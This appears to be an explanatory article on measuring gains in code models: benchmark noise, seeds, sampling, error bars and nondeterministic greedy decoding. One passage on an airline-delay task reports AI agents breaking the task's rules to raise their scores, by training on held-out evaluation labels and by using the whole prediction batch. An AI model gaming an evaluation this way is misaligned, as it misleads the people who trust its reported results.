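# When a measured improvement in a code model counts as evidence: single-seed and few-seed evaluations

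## What does a reported gain on a code benchmark consist of?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Researchers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming problems with an automatic check for each. When a laboratory changes a model, for example by training it further on samples of secure code, it usually runs the old and new versions on the same benchmark and reports the gain, which is the difference between their scores in percentage points.

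A measured gain combines the effect of the change being tested with chance. The number would have been somewhat different if the model had generated its answers again, if the benchmark had contained other problems of the same sort, or if the laboratory had repeated the training. The gain may also include systematic error, such as a faulty test that rejects good programs on every repetition. Many published comparisons do little to separate these parts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes an industry habit of printing the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

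### Tasks, programs and checks

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of 164 handwritten tasks. Each task gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description, and the model writes the rest. One description asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so the answer for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 is 12. The evaluation software runs the finished function in an isolated environment and checks its results with unit tests, an average of 7.7 per task. The function must pass every test to count as correct, so one wrong result scores the same as an empty answer.

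Older evaluations compared a program's text with a reference solution. But programs that look different can do the same thing, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones. Running the code avoids this problem. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from software projects, also uses this method for larger tasks. The model proposes a change to an existing code base, and the project's tests determine whether it passes. Still, a limited set of tests cannot establish that a program is correct, so *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) calls a program that passes "functionally plausible".

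Security benchmarks also check for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Some use a static analyser, a tool that searches the source code for known insecure patterns without running it. Others run the program on a hostile input and check the result. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) runs the programs. It has 119 tasks in five programming languages, and every task has both functional tests and a security test. A program that an attacker could stall fails when it exceeds a time limit, and a C program fails when a monitoring tool detects it reading memory outside its bounds.

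Security scores should be read alongside functional scores, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. The two scores can differ widely even for current models. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 32 models on the CWEval tasks. Of the programs that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, 94% passed the functional tests, but 28% passed those tests and failed the security test.

### What pass@1 measures

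The usual summary of a functional evaluation is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model solves task *i* in one attempt, and there are *N* tasks, then

pass@1 = (*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *p_N*) / *N*.

Nobody observes these probabilities directly. One run, that is, one pass of the model over all the tasks, yields a single pass or fail for each, and the share of passes is an estimate of pass@1. (Many papers call that observed share pass@1 as well, which hides the distinction.)

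On three HumanEval tasks, a single program written by one version of Codex, OpenAI's early code model, passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, according to Chen and colleagues. The average is 0.36, but a single run on only these three tasks could not score 36%. It would score 33% about three times in four, 67% in about 16% of runs, and 0% in about 8%. With more tasks, the lucky and unlucky outcomes partly cancel, but single runs still vary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a spread of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs on SWE-bench Verified.

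The remedy is to generate several programs per task. If *c* out of *n* programs pass, *c/n* is an estimate of *pᵢ*, and it gets better as *n* grows. Chen and colleagues used 200 programs per task and Santos de Moura and colleagues 100. The related measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it for each task as

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

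where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs, picked at random from the *n*, all fail. For *k* = 1 the whole expression reduces to *c/n*. Santos de Moura and colleagues treat *k* = 1 as the case closest to ordinary use, because a developer typically accepts a single completion.

### Sampling, temperature and greedy decoding

A language model can give different answers to the same task. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in *sampling* the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early in a program can lead to a different program.

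*Temperature* (*T*) is a setting that controls how much the draw favours more likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1 have probabilities of 69% and 31% at 0.5, and 88% and 12% at 0.2. The best temperature depends on the measure. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, where variety helps because one success in a hundred is enough. Scores measured at different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable.

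*Greedy decoding*, also called temperature 0, always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. Evaluators who use it generally produce one program per task because they expect a second to be identical, but this is less certain in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls the setting "theoretically deterministic" but still reports ten runs of its coding systems at temperature 0.

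### Three things called a seed

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of random choices. Papers on code models use "seed" for at least three different things, so a statement such as "we averaged over five seeds" means little unless the reader knows which one is meant.

The *training seed* fixes the random choices made in training. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) lists among these the starting values of the model's parameters, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) splits the seed into a "train seed" for the starting values and a "data seed" for the order of the data. A new training seed gives a new model from the same method. The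 seed also matters in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, even though most of the starting values then come from the existing model. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) documents substantially different performance when the same model is fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds.

The *sampling seed* applies after training. It fixes the random draws a model makes while generating answers, so a new sampling seed gives new programs from the same model. Greedy decoding makes no such draws.

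The evaluation itself also introduces randomness. An evaluator may pick a random subset of the tasks, or random worked examples to put in front of each task. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also names variation in the hardware and software environment. For example, a program that runs close to the time limit can pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Often no seed controls these sources of variation.

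Fixing a seed makes an experiment easier to repeat, though *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that everything else must stay the same. But a single seed gives only one of the many results the method could have produced, and that result may be better than typical by chance.

### Standard error, 95% interval and p-value

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 58 heads. Is the coin biased?

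A fair coin flipped 100 times gives 50 heads on average, but rarely exactly 50. The typical deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 heads, or 5 percentage points. This is the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A result of 58 heads is 1.6 standard errors above 50.

A *95% interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed result. For 58 heads it runs from about 48% to 68%. If many people each tossed a coin and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate of heads for that person's coin. The interval here includes both 50% and 65%, so the tosses are compatible with a fair coin and with one that lands heads 65% of the time.

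The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as far from the expected one as the result observed. A fair coin flipped 100 times gives 58 or more heads, or 42 or fewer, about 13% of the time, so a result of 58 heads has p = 0.13. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which here requires at least 61 heads or at most 39. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common biased coins are.

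The arithmetic carries over to benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and points out that a difference of two is unremarkable when the standard error of each score is five. For any pass-or-fail score Miller gives the formula

standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*),

where *s* is the share of passes and *n* the number of tasks. A model that passes half of HumanEval's 164 tasks therefore has a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% interval from about 42% to 58%. The formula treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger stock of similar ones. It also applies to one score at a time; for two models on the same tasks, a paired comparison, which matches their results task by task, is usually more precise.

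### A hypothetical example

In an invented example of a common kind, a research team fine-tunes a code model to write safer code. The team trains the model once, with one training seed, and evaluates it before and after training, using greedy decoding to generate one program per task. It uses one benchmark for security and another for functionality.

| Hypothetical results | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
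|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure outputs, 100 security tasks | 40 (40%) | 32 (32%) | 8 points fewer |
| Passes, 164 functional tasks | 82 (50.0%) | 80 (48.8%) | 1.2 points fewer |

The team claims "safer code at no cost in functionality". It could also report a fifth fewer vulnerabilities (8 of 40), but the evidence would be the same eight tasks. To claim that functionality is unaffected, the team treats a small loss as zero.

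Real evaluations look much like this. *RESCUE* (2025) gives a model security knowledge as it writes code, without fine-tuning. It was tested on 94 security scenarios and on ordinary coding benchmarks, including the 164 tasks of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The stated purpose of the ordinary benchmarks was to show that functional correctness did not suffer. SafeCoder, a fine-tuning method, is an even closer match. Peng and colleagues note that its original evaluation measured security and functionality on separate benchmarks and found much more secure code with no functional loss.

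### Three claims behind one number

The hypothetical team's sentence could mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

**This model did better on these tasks.** If the claim only records what happened, the count of 32 insecure outputs against 40 is enough to support it. If it means that the model would do better on the same 100 tasks again, the team has to repeat the runs and see whether the difference persists. The choice of tasks does not matter in either case, because the claim covers only these tasks. Wang thinks few evaluations have aims this narrow, and gives as exceptions a driving test with published questions and a list of important unsolved problems.

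The claim that a model is better on tasks of this kind treats the benchmark's 100 tasks as a sample of all the similar ones its makers could have written, so the evidence must account for chance in which tasks were chosen. Adding tasks reduces that uncertainty, whereas repeated runs on the same tasks reduce only the uncertainty that comes from generating the answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formally distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". According to the summary in NIST's *New Report*, the first is performance on the fixed set of questions and the second is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

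**This training method produces better models.** This claim is about the training method, and the fine-tuned model is one product of it. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between an artifact, which is a particular trained model, and the procedure that created it. To study the procedure behind BERT, a language model from Google, they trained 25 models that differed only in their starting values and the order of the data. The hypothetical team has only one model, so even testing it on ten thousand tasks would not show whether a second training seed would give the same improvement.

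Which claim matters depends on the reader. A company that wants to deploy this particular model can ignore the training seed, since it will never use another, but it needs to know how the model performs on tasks beyond the benchmark. A laboratory that wants to apply the method to its own model needs evidence about the method, and one training seed provides very little.

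## How much do scores differ between identical runs?

A team that runs the same model twice on the same tasks will usually get two different scores. *Run-to-run variation* is the spread of such scores. When each model has run only once, a gain no larger than this spread is weak evidence that one model is better, even on these tasks.

### Ten runs on 500 tasks

The main measurement for code comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, who tested agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the program that lets the model read files, run commands and see the results over many steps. They used three models: Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of it fine-tuned for software work; and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. They paired each model with two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, and ran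 each pair ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The table gives the mean share of tasks solved, followed by the standard deviation in percentage points, which is the typical distance of a single run from the mean.

| Agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
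| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier is the gap between an agent's best and worst run out of ten. For example, Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. This gap tends to widen as runs are added, so the standard deviation is the better figure to apply to other evaluations.

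Both scores in a comparison vary. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in this experiment, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. The paper warns that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may therefore be noise.

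Stronger commercial models also vary between runs, some more than others. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on changing web applications, includes three runs each of several Anthropic and OpenAI models. The grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 had standard deviations of about 0.025, while the gap between the two models was 0.001. Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

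Temperature 0 did not make the scores more repeatable, because the hardware and software that run a model do not reproduce its arithmetic exactly. In the table, the standard deviation is higher at temperature 0 for four of the six agents and the same for the other two. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so this is not good evidence that temperature 0 increases the variation. DeepSWE-preview also solved over a third fewer tasks at temperature 0.

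### How identical runs diverge

Each token a model generates depends on all the text before it, so one different token changes the probabilities of everything that follows. In an agent, the difference can also spread to the commands the model issues and the output it gets back. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* compares pairs of runs token by token. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. All four fall within about the first 1% of the run, so greedy decoding delays the first difference only slightly.

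Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a Paginator class that divides a long list into pages. One of the tasks is to let programmers loop over those pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, the first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second continued "Let me check the Django source code". The model then searched a single file in the first run and the whole directory in the second. In the first run, it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the task failed. In the second, it read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

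Identical runs can produce different programs and still get the same result. In the experiments in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different programs per experiment at temperature 0, and all of them were correct. The programs differed in things such as variable names and comments.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus expect longer runs to vary more, because an early difference has more steps in which to grow, but they did not test this by comparing short tasks with long ones. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 tasks with very short outputs, which require only correctly formed function calls, and repeated each task ten times at temperature 0. The result changed between runs on only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks, depending on the model. This fits the expectation, but these tasks differ from SWE-bench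 Verified in more than length.

### Why middling tasks vary most

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p*. An attempt scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its average score is *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the variance of its pass/fail result on that task is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at *p* = 0.1 or 0.9, and to about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. A task that the model always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to the variation between runs.

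If the attempts at different tasks are independent, their variances add up, and the standard deviation of a run's score over *N* tasks is

√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + … + *p_N*(1 − *p_N*)) / *N*.

Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how much their scores vary between runs. If a model solves each of 500 tasks with probability 0.5, its score has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. A model that always solves the same 250 tasks and never the others scores exactly 50% on every run.

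Real benchmarks fall in between. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so all the variation came from the other 35. For a score based on four attempts per task, the paper estimates a standard deviation of 1.01 points from the variation within tasks. Miller's formula for a pass-or-fail score, applied to the 512 attempts in such a score, gives 1.75 points. This is too high because the formula also counts differences in difficulty between tasks, which stay the same when the tasks are repeated. *AgentLens* (2026) also found that the variation was concentrated in part of its benchmark. Over five runs of one agent, 15 of 32 test cases always passed, one always failed, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

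Some agents vary much less than those in the table above. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports five runs of its system on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with scores from 79.6% to 80.6% and a standard deviation of 0.37 points. With only five runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.1 points, but a true value near 0.37 would mean that the agent almost always gets the same result on nearly every task. The comparison figure of 76.4% for the agent without Chronos is not based on repeated runs. A small spread does not mean that an agent is good. On *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark of improvements to existing code, one agent scored 0.0 in all five runs.

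The formula gives too low a figure when tasks depend on each other. Web-Bench, a benchmark of web development, groups its tasks into projects of 20, and failing one task can prevent the agent from attempting the rest. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested whether feedback from a simulated user helps agents on this benchmark. For some kinds of project the feedback was off, so the two setups were identical. Their scores on those projects still differed by 3.2 points, mainly because early failures in one group of projects prevented the agent from attempting any of the later tasks.

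### Solved at least once, or every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts at a task passed, the estimate of pass^k is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). The two measures differ most on tasks that the model solves about half the time. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 97%, but the probability that all five succeed is only 3%.

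At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The difference between the last two, 37.4 points, is the probability that five attempts at a randomly chosen task give mixed results. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%, a difference of 27.1 points. Devstral-2 had fewer unsettled tasks, and its run-to-run standard deviation was also smaller, at 1.1 points against 1.5. (The paper's abstract gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst cases. According to the body of the paper, that number is the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5.)

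The same pattern appears when a model writes a short program in a single response, without tools. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 recent LeetCode programming problems. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, mostly at temperature 0.3. The share of problems solved in all five runs was 2.4 to 17.8 percentage points lower than the average pass rate.

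The table shows four of the models with the longer prompt. The last column is calculated from the paper's average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the problems.

| Model | Average pass rate | Solved in all five runs | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 86.2% | 75% | about 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36% | about 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 43% | about 2 points |
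| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32% | about 1 point |

Gemini 2.5 Flash averages one point higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well within the variation between runs, but the number of problems it solved in all runs was seven lower. Qwen-Turbo is the most repeatable of the four models and also the weakest. It nearly always solves the same third of the problems and fails the rest.

Scores on 100 tasks are noisier than scores on 500, so these standard deviations are not directly comparable with those for SWE-bench Verified. Comparing the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is fairer. It ranges from about 0.01 to 0.07 for the models Zhou and colleagues tested, while the standard deviations of the SWE-bench agents imply values from about 0.02 to 0.16. Agents probably vary more per task, although the two studies also used different models, tasks and temperatures.

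### One task, 52 attempts

Pass/fail scores don't measure differences in quality among the programs that pass. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a task with a continuous score. They gave an agent working code that trains a model to predict whether an airline flight will leave late, and asked it to improve the predictions. They measured the AUC of the result on a million flights the agent had not seen. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen on-time one. The starting code had an AUC of 0.7148.

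One study paired three agent programs with two open models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. A team's score on a single run therefore depended about as much on the run as on the pairing. Very little of the variation between runs came from the scoring, which had a standard error of about 0.0005.

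Comparisons of a few runs were therefore unreliable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three runs from one pairing with every set of three from another on the same model. The pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, where chance would give 50%. For the closest pairings, even 52 runs leave some doubt about which is really weaker.

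A larger difference was detectable with enough runs. Replacing one of the models, GLM-5.3 Flash, with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average AUC by 0.0091, which was 7.1 standard errors from zero with about 150 runs on each side. But a team that ran each model once would still have seen the smaller model score higher 28% of the time.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules of the task, including the seven with the highest scores. In five of the ten, the agent's code trained on labelled data that the rules reserved for evaluation. In the other five, it calculated features from the whole batch of flights it was supposed to predict one by one. Excluding these ten runs lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the spread between the pairings' averages. The violations therefore matter mainly to anyone who runs an agent several times and keeps the top result without reading the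 code.

These figures all come from one task and may not carry over to others. They changed even when the researchers tested the same programs on flights from the following year. The standard deviation between runs fell to 0.0060 and the spread between pairings fell to 0.0021, though the variation between runs was still larger.

### Repeated runs of security tests

Repeated measurements of security are rarer. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares C++ code written by AI models and by people, notes that earlier security studies had not examined whether a model's vulnerability rate is stable from one sample to the next. It generates three solutions per model for each task.

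The formula *p*(1 − *p*) also applies to security checks, with *p* as the probability that the model writes an insecure program. In the hypothetical example, insecure outputs fell from 40 to 32 on 100 tasks. If the two models were as consistent as Qwen-Turbo was on LeetCode problems, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and an 8-point fall would be far too large to be run-to-run variation. If they were as inconsistent as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the standard deviation would be about 4 points, and the fall would be only two standard deviations. The team cannot tell which case applies from only one output per task from each model.

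## Why is greedy decoding not repeatable, and what would a repeatable score show?

The hypothetical team's second run may not produce the same programs, even though greedy decoding should in theory make it do so. The agents on SWE-bench Verified varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at their recommended settings. This variation comes from how computers add numbers. Engineers can now remove it, but a repeatable score can still be a poor guide to which model is better.

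### Addition depends on order

Computers store the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again after rounding. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010.

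Horace He gives a more extreme case in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums.

A language model computes many long sums for every token, and the rounding errors depend on the order of addition. These errors are tiny and usually make no difference because one token is clearly more probable than the rest. But if two tokens are almost tied, a different order can change which one comes first.

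### From server load to a different program

Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Some GPU operations do add numbers in order of arrival, but generating text with a language model normally uses none of them. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give exactly the same answers.

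The set of requests processed together changes between runs. A server groups requests that arrive close together into a batch, so the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The calculations run in kernels, small GPU programs that each perform one operation. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up the numbers for one request by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial sums at the end. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.

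Someone who sends the same prompt twice cannot see the other requests, so the difference between the two outputs looks random. To measure it, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model wrote 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

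In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of load by giving two models the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark at three load levels, with greedy decoding. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Neither model's score moved by more than about 0.3 points, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled.

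The effect was known in code generation well before this explanation. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent each problem to GPT-3.5 five times at temperature 0. On 18% of HumanEval tasks, no test produced the same output from all five programs. On CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems, the share was 44%. The researchers described the cause as controversial. When they asked for all five programs in a single request, the programs were almost always identical, which fits the batch explanation well if the server processed them together.

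### Numerical precision

How often a near-tie between two tokens is decided differently from one run to the next also depends on how finely the computer rounds. Most models run in one of two 16-bit formats, BF16, which stores 7 binary digits of the fraction, or FP16, which stores 10. The 32-bit format FP32 stores 23.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the score across the set-ups on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

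| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.31 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer and so pass through more near-ties. The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a standard deviation of 9% on a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

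In the first run of one pair, the probabilities of the next word were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have", so the model wrote "know". In the second run, they were 46.64% and 46.65%, so it wrote "have".

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation and quotes their paper as an example of it. The disagreement doesn't affect the measurements, since under both explanations changing the hardware or the batch size alters the order of addition.

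With FP32, rounding is much less likely to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, but memory use and running time roughly double. Yuan and colleagues also propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to FP32 for calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its outputs diverged.

### The price of exact repetition

Adding the numbers in a fixed order removes the problem, which finer rounding only reduces. Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. When a long sum has to be split, the kernels fix the length of each piece instead of the number of pieces. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

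With the first version, a test of 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26. An improved kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that a single request needing exact repetition forces the whole batch onto the slower kernels, and reports a case in which this cut the server's output by 56%.

The slowdown from deterministic decoding has since shrunk. Xin and colleagues measured the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve language models, at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. It keeps many of the fast kernels but fixes in advance which ones the server will use. Detent guarantees repeatable output only within one installation with one group of settings, so a laboratory with different GPUs may still get different code from the same model.

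### Zero spread with an error left over

Suppose the hypothetical team adopts such a system. The team's fine-tuned model now passes 80 of the 164 functional tasks on every run, so repeating the evaluation adds no information. The standard deviation between runs is zero, but the score still has error because the tasks are a sample and the model comes from a single training seed. The system also resolves each near-tie the same way every time, though that choice is no more correct than the alternative.

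In Xin and colleagues' accuracy test, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.63% on GSM8K under SGLang's deterministic mode and 94.16% under one configuration of Detent, a difference of seven problems. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but both scores are repeatable, so rerunning either setup, however many times, would not have revealed that.

When two tokens are almost equally likely, fine-tuning can change which one greedy decoding picks, just as rounding can. In an invented example, a model can write either token A or token B at one point in a task. All programs that continue with A pass, and all that continue with B fail.

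| Hypothetical model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Greedy result | Success rate with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.1% | 49.9% | pass | 50.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 49.9% | 50.1% | fail | 49.9% |

Fine-tuning lowered the model's chance of solving the task by only 0.2 percentage points, but its greedy score fell from 100% to 0% and will be 0% on every repetition. If the probability of A had been 90%, a change this small would not have affected the greedy result.

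Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a switch. For each token the model calculates a score *z*, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to *e* to the power *z*. If A is ahead and a disturbance changes the scores from *z* to *z′*, B overtakes A when

(*z′_B* − *z_B*) − (*z′_A* − *z_A*) > *z_A* − *z_B*.

In words, B must gain on A by more than the gap between their scores. That gap is 0.004 when the probabilities are 50.1% and 49.9%, and 2.2 when they are 90% and 10%. Du and colleagues estimate that changing a small model, TinyLlama, from BF16 to FP16 typically shifts the difference between two scores by about 0.04. A shift of that size is large enough to overcome the first gap but far too small to overcome the second. They derived the condition for changes in number format, but the algebra is the same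 when the shift comes from new weights.

Between two models, some benchmark tasks switch from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. These tasks are called *discordant*. If *d* tasks switch independently, and each is equally likely to switch in either direction, the net change in the number of tasks passed has a standard deviation of √*d*. On a benchmark of 164 tasks, two equally good models with 16 discordant tasks would typically differ by four tasks, or 2.4 percentage points.

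The number of tasks that switch varies widely. Du and colleagues ran the same models in BF16 and FP16, each of which gave identical outputs when repeated. On 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B answered 9 correctly only in BF16 and 10 correctly only in FP16, so its overall score moved by one point. For Llama-3.2-3B, only 2 in 100 switched. Test results for short programs also seem fairly robust. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B wrote different text for 74% of the tasks, but the test result changed on only four tasks (2.4%). Even so, four switches give a standard deviation of two tasks, equal to the entire functional loss in the hypothetical example.

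Research on compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, has found the same pattern. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these switches "flips" and observed them in both directions between models with similar scores. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models had solved different tasks.

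Singh also compared two compression methods. On GSM8K their scores differed by 0.58 points, while 9.1% of the results switched in one direction and 8.5% in the other. Both methods use a small sample of text to set the compressed weights. Changing only that sample reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 comparisons. Compression can damage a model, so some of the switches may reflect differences in quality, but a ranking that depends on the sample is weak evidence that one method is better.

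### What greedy decoding is good for

Exact repetition is useful in engineering. After updating the server software, an engineer can run a few hundred tasks once, and any change in the output shows that the update altered the calculation. A developer can replay a failure token by token, and an auditor can check that a published program came from the stated model. *LLM-42* describes debugging and verification as the main uses of deterministic generation. A greedy score is also the right one for a product that uses greedy decoding, provided the evaluation uses the same settings.

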